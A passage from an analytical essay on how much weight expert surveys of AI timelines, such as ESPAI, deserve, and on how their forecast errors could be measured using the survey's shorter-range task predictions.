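Both corrections make sense only if the survey is a useful starting point, and some researchers doubt that it should carry much weight. RAND's review points out that the field has no resolved forecasts of general AI to calibrate against. It recommends treating forecasts as scenarios to plan for, as defence planners prepare for a conflict without first agreeing on its probability. It also suggests naming in advance the events that would force a change of plan, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help.

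This is sensible advice for choices that have to work across many possible dates. But planners still need probabilities, because they can't prepare equally for everything and have to decide how much to spend on the possibility that HLMI arrives within five years. A plan that is worthwhile at 10% will usually be worthwhile at 13%, so the widening again makes little practical difference.

In 2015, AI Impacts gave several reasons to doubt forecasts of AI timelines: AI resembles fields in which experts have predicted poorly, individual forecasts differ by a century or so, and old forecasts looked much like new ones. AI Impacts still concluded that pooled forecasts could be fairly informative. Grace and colleagues take a similar position on their own survey.

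Giving a survey less weight means giving more to something else, such as extrapolations of computing power or the views of company leaders. Those sources have no record of correct HLMI forecasts either. A reader who rejects the survey because of its shared error should also check for shared error in whatever replaces it.

### No polling-style correction so far

Election forecasters use past misses to decide how much variance to add, but no one appears to have published a similar correction for AI timeline surveys. AI Impacts' estimate of two decades is the closest thing to a published shift, but it did not come from scored forecasts. Adamczewski's reanalysis pools and displays the answers differently but adds no error term for bias that all respondents share.

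ESPAI's shorter-range questions offer the most direct way to measure the survey's forecast errors. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. By the mid-2030s, AI Impacts could compare most of the predicted dates with what happened. It could take the logarithm of the actual wait divided by the predicted wait for each task, then calculate the average error and its spread. Tasks that were still not feasible would have to be included as waits of unknown length, because leaving them out would make progress look faster than it was.

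The resulting estimate would still be rough. If the errors for different tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the 33 tasks provide about as much information about the average error as two independent tasks would. AI Impacts would learn more by repeating the exercise with each later survey, although many of the same surprises would affect successive surveys. The analyst would also have to decide how far an error about folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model applies to forecasts of machines that can do everything.
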